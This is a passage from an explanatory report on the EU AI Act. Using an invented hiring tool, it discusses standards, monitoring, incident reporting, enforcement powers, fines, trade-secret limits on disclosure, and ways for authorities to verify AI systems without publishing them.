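| Logs | From tests | From tests, including any it orders | From real use |
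| Oversight | The planned measures | The planned measures and any tests it orders | The overseers at work |
| Inside the system | Whatever the provider built | Trained model, as a last resort | Source code, as a last resort |

Only the last column includes the conditions in which oversight usually fails, such as a recruiter having one morning to check 400 applications.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

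The Act's requirements are broad, so providers want technical standards that turn them into specific tasks. Under Article 40, an authority must presume that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement. The presumption applies only once the Official Journal cites the standard, and only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement.

The content of a standard therefore matters. If a standard on accuracy required only one overall figure, the software firm could publish its 92 per cent, and an authority that wanted to know about the 800 suitable applicants would have to prove that the firm had broken the law despite meeting the standard. If the standard required sensitivity, the firm would have to publish the 60 per cent or justify another solution.

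The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each harmonised standard before citing it, and that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed compliant. "Automatically" is slightly too strong, because Article 79 requires an authority that restricts a system to report whether the problem came from shortcomings in a standard. The legislators therefore expected that a system might follow a standard and still break the law.

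#### The one standard cited so far

As of early December 2026, the Official Journal appears to have cited only one standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The citation followed on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

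The standard concerns the provider's procedures more than the finished product. The October 2025 draft has clauses on product documentation, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and incident reports. A provider could follow these procedures and still sell a tool that gives recruiters no usable explanation of a score.

It is also unclear whether the presumption covers the quality management requirements in Article 17. Article 40(1) grants it for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, and the European Commission's request to the standards bodies likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment's provision on joint standards with product law mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators probably assumed that one already existed. A provider would be unlikely to lose a case over the unclear wording of Article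 40(1).

Customers may also confuse EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard for managing AI that many companies are certified to. ETUC explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is not meant to be harmonised under the Act. A certificate to that standard may show that a vendor is well organised, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

#### The standards still missing

The other standards are at different stages, according to the listings of national standards bodies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the stage most of them had reached in July.

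| Subject | Standard | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, Article 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management, Article 9 | prEN 18228 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Data and bias, Article 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026, consultation expected in September |
| Logging, Article 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until July or August 2026, depending on the country |
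| Transparency, Article 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft listed for January 2027 |
| Human oversight, Article 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Consultation until 7 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Article 15 | prEN 18282 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |

If the other standards move at the same pace as the quality management standard, those on risk management and cybersecurity would reach the Official Journal in April 2027, and the one on transparency would come last.

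A late standard means more work and less certainty for the hiring tool's provider, but the firm would use internal control anyway. It affects providers of biometric systems more, because they cannot choose internal control without a complete set of standards. Delays in writing standards therefore increase demand for notified bodies.

The Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline or if their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has not cited a standard for the same requirement in the Official Journal and will not cite one within a reasonable time. The Commission should therefore raise any objection about fundamental rights before it cites a standard, since common specifications may no longer be available afterwards.

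#### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, and in 2026 the European Union added Article 26, which sets out deployers' obligations. The addition matters for human oversight because no planned standard is mainly for deployers. The guidelines could explain, for example, whether the "necessary support" for an overseer includes enough time to read each application.

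The Commission had not yet published these guidelines in May 2026, and Article 96 sets no deadline for them. In the amendment's recitals, the legislators urged the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", so employers have no date to plan around. Separate guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027.

### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and to use this data to check that the system still complies. The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template to give providers more flexibility.

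A provider's monitoring can reveal problems that no single customer would notice. Suppose 40 employers use the hiring tool, and each finds three rejections in a year caused by a misread two-column CV. Each employer sees three isolated mistakes, but the software firm could see 120 with the same cause.

The firm needs its customers' help to monitor the system after sale. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the contract should specify what employers send and how often. The most useful data would be the rejections that recruiters reopened and their reasons for doing so. These records cover only mistakes that somebody noticed, so if customers never check rejections, the data could look reassuring even when the system is making mistakes.

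Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if applicants use AI to write CVs that the hiring tool scores highly, the tool's original test results could become out of date even though nobody has changed the tool.

### Reports of serious incidents

A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadline depends on what happened.

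| Incident | Report at the latest |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| Widespread infringement, roughly one that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

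These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it informs the authority. The software firm, for example, could not retrain its tool before informing the authority if doing so might hide what caused the incident.

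A hiring tool is most likely to cause an incident of the last kind, such as unlawful discrimination, which is much harder to recognise than a death. One mistaken rejection does not breach equality law, but rejecting 70 per cent of suitable applicants over 50 and 30 per cent of younger ones might. To establish a breach, a company would have to compare the two groups and conclude that the difference had no lawful justification. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider or employer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never compares the groups may never have anything to report.

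Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices, and Annex III providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries and malfunctions under the other laws. When an authority receives a report of a breach, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

### What authorities can inspect

Market surveillance authorities can act without waiting for a report. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, including a rejected applicant, can complain to them. Financial supervisors check most AI systems used by banks and insurers, and product safety authorities check those in regulated products.

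Under Article 74, providers must give an authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, if it needs them for its work. It can also request logs. An authority can have the source code only if two conditions are met:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements
- it has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or they have proved insufficient

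The authority must keep what it learns confidential. It would seldom need the hiring tool's code, because a neural network's code shows little about why an applicant over 50 scored 34. The training data might show that past recruiters rarely invited older people to interviews.

General product safety law also allows authorities to make unannounced inspections and obtain samples under a false identity, and the AI Act lets them use these powers remotely. An inspector could subscribe to the hiring tool as an employer and upload pairs of applications that differ only in dates that suggest the applicant's age. This test would be cheap, and the software firm could not prepare for it.

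If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. That may be too little time to retrain and retest a hiring tool properly, so the company might have to suspend it. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from the national market. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must take similar steps.

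Authorities can also challenge a provider that has declared its own system exempt under Article 6(3). This check matters because an exempt system does not have to go through conformity assessment.

### Access for bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body may know far more about discrimination in hiring than the market surveillance authority that inspects AI products. Article 77 therefore gives equality bodies access to documents created under the Act when their work requires it. They originally had the right to request the documents directly. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if it does not already have them.

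The intermediary could help an equality body that lacks technical staff, but it could also cause delay. The authority must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. According to recital 36 of the EU's amending regulation, the new procedure does not limit powers that these bodies have under other laws, so an equality body that can already demand records from an employer under national law can still do so.

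If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were violated, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system, and the authority must involve the body closely. The equality body could choose the pairs of applications used to test the hiring tool, for example to see how it treats people whose work history has a gap for parental leave.

### The AI Office

The 2026 amendment moved some systems from national supervision to the AI Office, which now has exclusive responsibility in two situations:

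- the same company or group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on
- the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine

The first group has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police forces or financial institutions. National authorities supervise the software firm's hiring tool if it is built on another company's model, but the AI Office supervises a hiring tool sold by the model's own developer. Employers that use the developer's tool remain under national supervision, so an investigation into both the tool and the people overseeing it would need two authorities to cooperate.

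Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers similar to those of competition authorities. It can demand information, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can order a company to explain its system and to preserve data, which would stop the company from deleting logs after six months. It can make a company's promises legally binding and must publish its decisions.

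A company that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €730 million a year, or €2 million a day, the maximum would be €100,000 a day. If the AI Office finds a breach, it can also recover the full cost of its supervision.

National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. If a national investigation cannot proceed because a model's developer withholds information, the AI Office can enforce access to that information and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office is responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of the systems it supervises, but it must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

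### Fines

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover. For most breaches by providers and deployers, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher. For giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1 per cent, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps.

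| Invented company | Annual turnover | Maximum for most breaches | Maximum for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small software firm | €20 million | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €150 million | €4.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |

The lower limits protect small firms from bankruptcy, but they also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the small software firm could save €200,000 by skipping tests on older applicants. Even if regulators always imposed the maximum fine, the fine alone would deter the firm only if it expected more than a one-in-three chance of being caught. The risk of losing the right to sell its only product would probably deter it more.

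The amendment also added a fine, subject to the same limits, for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), the duties to pass information along the supply chain. The maker of a hiring tool can now be fined for refusing to disclose a known flaw to a company that rebrands the tool, as can a model supplier for failing to agree in writing what information it will provide.

This new fine applies to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of "operator" does not include a company that only labels data or sells an ordinary software component. Article 25(4) still requires such a company to make a written agreement, but an authority might struggle to fine it for refusing.

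Article 99's list of breaches also omits Article 27 on fundamental rights impact assessments and Article 86 on explanations, so member states have to set their own penalties for breaching them. The AI Office can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover if a company it supervises breaches any provision that applies to it. Two employers that ignored a request for an explanation could face very different penalties, depending on who built their hiring tools.

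### The dispute over self-assessment and private standards

Critics object that the Act leaves decisions about fundamental rights to companies with an interest in the outcome. Article 9, for example, requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under internal control, the software firm, which earns more if it accepts the risk, must therefore decide whether recommending the rejection of 800 suitable people a year is acceptable.

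Defenders reply that outside assessors have weaknesses too. The provider pays them, they see the system before real overseers use it, and a shortage of them could keep useful products off the market. The provider also knows its system best and takes legal responsibility by signing the declaration. If internal control works badly, Article 43(6) lets the Commission require a notified body for other Annex III systems without a new law, as long as it considers how many assessors are available.

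The shortage is a good reason to start with internal control, but not to keep it indefinitely for tools that screen thousands of people. Article 43(6) also requires the Commission to consider how effective internal control has been. Authorities could collect evidence for this by inspecting a random sample of self-assessed hiring tools in the first year rather than waiting for complaints.

Critics object that private organisations draft standards behind closed doors. The standards then gain legal force without a parliamentary vote. According to ETUC, the committee writing the AI standards had 195 eligible participants in spring 2025. Large companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings than an organisation representing job applicants can.

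In reply, standards bodies can point to the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) shows that ANEC believes the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards against unfair AI. The national standards bodies also refused to approve the first draft, so the committee's members cannot settle the text alone, and the Commission still has to review the result.

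These replies show that outsiders can influence a standard, but not that rights receive enough weight in it. The main text of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has requirements on risks to fundamental rights. But its procedures for consulting affected people about those rights are in an annex marked "informative", so a provider can follow the standard without using them. The software firm could therefore gain the benefits of the standard without asking any older job seekers about its tool.

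Engineers are well placed to decide how a log should record the time or how to make a stop button reliable, but they have no special authority to decide how many suitable older applicants a tool may reject. A standard could leave that decision to lawmakers and courts while still requiring the provider to measure the number rejected, state the limit it chose and give reasons. Authorities and equality bodies could then challenge the limit openly.

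### Whether authorities and assessors are ready

The postponement of the high-risk rules gave national authorities more time to prepare. An authority needs staff who can read a test report, examine a data set and judge whether an overseer has enough time to do the job. If a country appoints its authority late, the staff may have to learn these skills as the first complaints arrive.

Notified bodies already designated under product laws can also assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 of the European Union's amending regulation describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the rules for Annex I systems apply on 2 August 2028. The article sets only the application deadline. If the recital is right, a body whose application is still pending in August 2028 could not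 assess the products that need assessment.

Bodies will also be designated for specific kinds of system, using codes listed in a new Annex XIV. The codes cover products, biometric uses and types of technology, including agentic AI. A body with experience of image recognition would need to show separate competence before it could assess an agent.

Providers and authorities can practise in regulatory sandboxes, where a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have access to a sandbox by 2 August 2027, only four months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. When the testing ends, the authority writes a report that the provider can use in its conformity assessment. The report is published only if both agree, so other providers may learn little from systems that fail.

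It also matters whether different assessors would reach the same conclusion about the same system. prEN 18285, a conformity assessment framework, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Article 38 requires notified bodies to coordinate their work but does not mention having several bodies assess the same system.

Such a comparison would be simple to run. Suppose two notified bodies check the same face recognition system against 50 requirements. Both pass it on 40, both fail it on 2, and each fails it on 4 requirements that the other passes it on. They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84 per cent.

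That sounds reassuring, but each body passes 88 per cent of the requirements, so they would often agree by chance. Two bodies that handed out passes at random, at the same rate, would agree in 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 79 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.84 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.24

An agreement score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance. The bodies agreed on only two of the ten requirements that at least one of them considered unmet, so the provider's result would depend heavily on which body it had chosen. The notified bodies could run this test on a real file before the rules apply. The Commission's guidelines would most need to explain the requirements on which the bodies disagreed most.

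## Trade secrets and who may see what

A market surveillance authority can read the hiring tool's whole technical file, but the employer that relies on the tool has no right to see it. The Act divides access this way largely to protect trade secrets. EU law defines that term more narrowly than companies often do when they apply it to anything they would rather not publish.

### What counts as a trade secret

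The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets three conditions, and information must meet all of them:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

According to Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, this was the first definition of a trade secret common to all member states. It can cover an unusual combination of well-known facts, but it excludes trivial information. Some parts of the hiring tool meet the definition better than others.

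| Part of the hiring tool | Is it plausibly a trade secret? | What would end the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers the model learned in training | Yes | Publishing the model |
| Source code | Yes, except for open-source parts | Publishing the code |
| Training data | The collection probably is, but public documents in it are not | Publishing the data set |
| List of features | Only if it contains something competitors would not guess | Naming the features in letters to applicants |
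| Cut-off of 60 points | Perhaps, unless each employer sets its own | Telling rejected applicants |
| Error rates | Doubtful | Registering the tool in the public EU database |

Error rates are the most disputed item. The software firm could argue that its sensitivity of 60 per cent has commercial value as a secret, because customers might leave if they knew it. But under the directive's recitals there should also be a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and hiding a weakness from customers who are entitled to know about it is a poor one. The firm can't rely on secrecy anyway once it registers the tool, because the instructions for use, which should include the error rates, then become public.

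A firm can tell its customers something and still keep it a trade secret. The cut-off can remain secret if all 40 employers who know it have signed a confidentiality clause. If the firm emailed it to them without one, a court would probably find that the firm had not taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Even a genuine trade secret protects its holder less than a patent would. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, a competitor may discover the secret independently, or work it out by testing a product it lawfully has, unless a valid contract forbids that testing. Disclosure that EU or national law requires is also lawful, and the recitals preserve people's right of access to their own personal data. The software firm therefore cannot use the directive to refuse an authority's request under the AI Act. The employer also cannot use it to deny a rejected applicant any explanation, because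 the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on the GDPR requires an authority or court to weigh a claim of secrecy.

### How the Act divides access

| Who | What they may see | What they usually cannot demand |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The database entry for most Annex III systems, with the instructions for use | Technical documentation, data sets, logs, model |
| Affected person | Also a notice that the system is in use, an explanation of certain decisions, and their own data, such as a score | Other people's data, the model |
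| Deployer | Instructions for use and the logs it controls | Technical documentation, training data, weights |
| Firm integrating a component | What its written agreement with the supplier provides and, for most general-purpose models, the Annex XII information | Weights and code, unless the agreement includes them |
| Notified body | The complete technical documentation, the data sets where necessary and, as a last resort, the trained model | Material unrelated to its assessment |
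| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and logs and, as a last resort, source code | Data not strictly necessary for its task |

#### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must protect the data against intrusion and delete them when they are no longer needed. Article 31(7) binds the staff of notified bodies to professional secrecy.

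If an authority closes a case and deletes the hiring tool's training data under the deletion rule, it cannot compare them with the data for the next version. The provider's ten-year duty to keep records covers documents but not data sets, so the original data may no longer exist anywhere.

Authorities can still warn the public despite their duty of confidentiality, because Article 78(4) preserves the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings. An authority could announce that the tool rejects 70 per cent of suitable applicants over 50 and still keep its weights confidential. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in the trade secrets directive, which protect journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An engineer who disclosed that the software firm had concealed the figures for older applicants could rely on those exceptions. Under Article 87, the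 EU's whistleblowing law also protects people who report breaches of the Act.

When a police force, immigration authority or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The market surveillance authority can consult it there or obtain a copy at once, but only staff with the right security clearance may look at it.

#### Secrets between companies

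Article 25(5) preserves the protection of trade secrets when a provider has to help the company that has taken over its role. Recital 88 does the same for companies that supply components. Neither sets out what happens if the new provider needs information that the old one wants to keep secret.

Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has expressly required companies to disclose known limitations and failure modes. This duty would mean little if companies could generally avoid it by claiming trade secrecy, so the better reading is that secrecy affects only how they disclose a flaw. Suppose the software firm knows that its tool misreads two-column CVs, and a company that now sells the tool under its own name asks about known failures. On this reading, the firm must disclose the flaw, but it could do so under a confidentiality agreement, for example, and it can describe what goes wrong without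 handing over the code that causes it.

The Act provides no neutral party to resolve such disputes before the sale. A company that needs the information will have to negotiate, sue or complain to an authority, and a small company may buy a different component instead. Companies that need the information should settle these questions in the contract, while they can still choose another supplier.

#### The AI Office's files

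A company under investigation by the AI Office needs to see the evidence against it, some of which may come from competitors or customers. Article 75d gives it access to the file, under negotiated terms that protect others' business secrets. If the parties cannot agree, the AI Office sets the terms. The company has no access to the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. The AI Office may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so a supplier cannot block a case by marking a decisive test report confidential.

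This right belongs to the accused company. An applicant whose complaint started the investigation gets no access to the file under Article 75d and will have to wait for the published decision. That decision must name the parties and give the main content, but it must also take account of confidential information. She could also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access to documents. The iBorderCtrl case suggests how much she might obtain that way.

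### The iBorderCtrl case

iBorderCtrl was a research project on border control, which the EU began funding in 2016. Part of it was meant to detect lies from the tiny facial movements of travellers answering questions, as the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked for the documents on the project's approval and development.

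The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, considered 15 development documents. One was already public, and the agency released three in part and refused the other 11, including the reports on ethics and on the risk of stigmatising people. It argued that competitors could copy the consortium's methods and exploit its weaknesses when bidding for contracts, that investors might lose interest, and that publication could harm the members' reputations.

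Breyer sued. The judges ordered the agency to give them the confidential versions, which they read without showing them to him. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) found that the agency had withheld too much in nine of the 14 documents it had wholly or partly refused. Details of the consortium's technology in the ethics and legal reports could stay secret. But the reports also summarised EU border policy and the law, based partly on public websites. The agency had not shown that this compilation of public information added anything worth protecting, although such compilations can have commercial value.

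The agency had also described one document as an ethical and legal assessment of the technology, but it was the ethics adviser's CV and letter of acceptance. The argument about reputation failed too, because it was well known that such a system raises ethical and legal concerns. The agency had never answered the part of the request about the project's approval.

Breyer lost on the information that mattered most to travellers. The court accepted that the public has an interest in an informed democratic debate about such technology, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. But the court considered that the results the consortium would have to publish satisfied that interest, since iBorderCtrl was only research. Breyer objected that this kept information about the technology's legality, false positives and risk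 of discrimination secret. The judgment supports his point about false positives, since the report that analysed them was among those the agency could partly withhold.

He appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. De Bandt reports that it still found two errors in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had treated the right of EU institutions and member states to see project results as a safeguard for the public, although they must keep what they learn confidential. It had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that such a duty does not create a presumption of compliance and cannot justify refusing documents that people need to check. Both points were supplementary to the General Court's main reasoning, so correcting them did not change the result.

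The second correction could matter for the AI Act, because a provider's signed declaration of conformity is also a promise to respect the rules. By the same logic, that promise should not be a reason to keep the evidence confidential. Patrick Breyer went further in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, where he said the released pages proved that everyone involved knew the lie detector would be illegal. This is his interpretation as a party to the case, and neither court made such a finding.

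The two judgments concern documents held by EU bodies, so they apply directly to the AI Office but not to a national authority or a private company. They also interpret an exception for "commercial interests", which is broader than the definition of a trade secret. A lie detector sold to border guards would now be high-risk under Annex III, and its provider would have to test its accuracy and tell the guards the result. Travellers still could not look up the result, because the detector's database entry would be in the restricted section.

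### Whether disclosure allows copying

Companies have a reasonable case for secrecy. The recitals of the trade secrets directive note that small firms rely on secrets even more than large ones, and that nobody can undo a public disclosure. With AI, companies mainly fear that competitors will copy the system, people will game it and attackers will exploit it.

A competitor could not rebuild the hiring tool from its instructions for use, which contain its purpose, error rates and oversight measures but not its weights or training data. The Annex IV file would be much more useful to them because it explains the design choices and how the firm selected its data. That is a good reason to show the file to authorities but not publish it.

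The easier way to copy the tool is to use it. Suppose it calculated a score by adding up 30 features, each multiplied by a weight:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

A customer who submits an application with every feature set to zero learns b. Changing one feature at a time then reveals one weight per query, so 31 queries reproduce the whole model. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models on Amazon's and BigML's online services almost perfectly, some with fewer than 2,000 queries. Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two older OpenAI language models for less than $20, but not the other layers.

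An employer that screens 20,000 applications a year also collects 20,000 scored examples, which might be enough to train a fair imitation of the hiring tool. The tool's vendor accepts this risk when it sells access. It can limit the risk by contract, by capping queries, or by showing a recommendation without an exact score, although hiding the score would also make the result harder for recruiters to interpret.

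Explanations to applicants reveal a little more. A letter stating that a certificate was worth 11 points would reveal one weight of a simple additive model. If each letter revealed two weights, a competitor would need to find at least 15 rejected applicants willing to share their letters to learn all 30, which would take longer than subscribing to the tool.

### Whether disclosure allows gaming and attacks

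The risk of gaming is a better argument for secrecy, but it depends on what people can change. An applicant who learns that a bookkeeping certificate raises her score might take the course, which would make her more suitable. She might also lie about having one, but the employer can check. Gaming is mainly a problem with features that are easy to fake and are weak evidence of suitability, such as how often a CV repeats words from the job advertisement.

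If publishing that feature helped 5 per cent of the 17,200 unsuitable applicants whom the tool now rejects, and no suitable ones, another 860 people would get through. The tool would recommend advancing 2,860 people instead of 2,000, and the share who are suitable would fall from 60 to 42 per cent. That would harm the employer, but it would also show that the tool had been rewarding vocabulary, a weakness that paid CV advisers would probably find anyway. The firm could reasonably keep the exact rule secret while it replaces the feature.

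Disclosing the error rates does not create this problem, because knowing that the tool misses 40 per cent of suitable applicants does not help anyone improve a CV.

The weights are the most sensitive part for security, because an attacker who has them can search for inputs that fool the model without sending the provider any suspicious queries. Breyer argued in court that outsiders can trust software only if they can examine its code for weaknesses. Such openness works well for encryption, where a secret key protects the user even if everyone knows the method. A hiring model has no such key, so publishing its weights would help attackers as well as researchers. The firm has to state in the instructions the level of cybersecurity it tested, but it can do so without describing an unrepaired flaw.

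### Secrecy in public services

The claim of secrecy is weakest when a public authority uses the system. A welfare office does not compete for customers, the people it assesses cannot go to another one, and it has to give reasons for its decisions. Its software supplier may have legitimate trade secrets, but these rarely include the office's grounds for treating someone as a fraud risk.

The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined official records, to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. It withheld the risk model and the indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour if they knew them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because outsiders could not adequately verify how the system worked. The court did not require governments to publish every fraud indicator,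 but it would not accept the government's assurances about a model it could not check.

In iBorderCtrl, similarly, the agency's reasons sounded plausible until judges read the documents. One case cannot show how often public bodies claim too much secrecy, and in most of the nine documents only part of the text should have been public. But without a lawsuit, nobody outside the project would have discovered that a supposed ethics assessment was a CV. A city council can avoid many such disputes by making disclosure a condition of purchase. For example, it could require the supplier of a hiring tool to let the council publish the features, the cut-off and the error rates for each group, while keeping the weights and code secret.

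### Checking a system without publishing it

#### Inspection on the premises

An inspector can read the files in the provider's office and leave without a copy. The inspector sees what documents, data and code the firm holds, and can question the people who wrote them. American courts have long used a similar arrangement in patent cases, where the other side's experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection. The General Court followed the same principle when it read the iBorderCtrl reports in private, though the judges received copies.

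A week-long inspection at the software firm by two inspectors would take about 80 working hours, plus preparation. Even then, the model they inspect might not be the one employers use. To check, they can compare a hash of the model file with the hash of the version running on the firm's live servers.

#### Secure query access

An authority can also test a system from outside by sending it cases and recording the results. Article 74(12) provides for remote access through a programming interface where appropriate. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models from leading developers, so companies can give a public body access to a model without publishing it.

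An authority could run the paired age test on the hiring tool with 1,000 pairs of applications, changing only the dates. Suppose the tool rejects only the older version in 60 pairs and only the younger version in 20, and treats both versions alike in the other 920. If age made no difference, the 80 unequal results should split roughly evenly. A standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, gives

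(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and a result of 20 less than once in 10,000. Without seeing any code, the authority would have strong evidence that the dates affect the outcome. Preparing the pairs at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and the queries should cost little.

The test covers only the cases the authority thought of. A dishonest provider could also recognise the authority's account and treat applications from it more carefully, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Testing through an ordinary customer's account makes the test harder to detect.

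#### Independent experts

An expert could help an authority judge questions that querying the hiring tool can't settle, such as whether it made sense to train the tool on recruiters' past invitations. Article 75a allows the AI Office to appoint outside experts and auditors, and Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing centres that can advise national authorities. Courts already use experts this way, as the Vienna court did in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

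At a hypothetical rate of €1,200 a day, a 20-day review would cost €24,000. That is modest for a tool used by 40 employers, but too much for one rejected applicant. Good experts may also be hard to find, because many people who understand hiring software work for companies that sell it. The rest of the public must trust the expert, so the authority should publish the questions, methods and conclusions even if the evidence stays confidential.

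#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular secret model produced a particular result. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, which hides the weights but prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider can then prove facts about the weights without revealing them.

A toy example with two weights shows the principle. A model gives 2 points for each year of experience and 5 for a certificate. For each weight w, the firm picks a secret random number r and publishes the remainder when 2ʷ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. With random numbers 4 and 2, the commitments are:

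- experience: 2² × 3⁴ = 324, remainder 2
- certificate: 2⁵ × 3² = 288, remainder 12

An applicant has two years of experience and a certificate, so her score is 2 × 2 + 5 = 9. The firm reveals the score and the matching sum of the random numbers, 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. Anyone can now combine the published commitments in the same proportions to get 2² × 12 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. The claimed score and random sum give 2⁹ × 3¹⁰, which also leaves a remainder of 2, so the score is consistent with the commitments. If the firm had claimed a score of 8 with the same random sum, the remainder would have been 1.

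The checker never sees the individual weights. With numbers this small, the firm could easily find a false answer that fits, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Enough scores would still reveal the weights of a model this simple, just as ordinary queries would.

Neural networks need more elaborate methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, which take far more computing than running the model. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving all 20,000 of the hiring tool's scores would take 5,000 hours of computing, while a random sample of 200 would take 50. Newer methods may be faster.

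A provider could also prove that its committed model reached a sensitivity of 60 per cent on a test set. The authority would have to supply the test set, because the provider could otherwise choose easy applications. Even then, the proof would show only how the model performed on those cases, not whether the labels were right or whether a recruiter read anything before confirming a rejection.

No authority appears to require such proofs under the Act so far. For the hiring tool, the firm could deposit a hash of each model version with the authority at almost no cost. An inspector could later use the hash to check whether the firm had kept the version that rejected a particular applicant.
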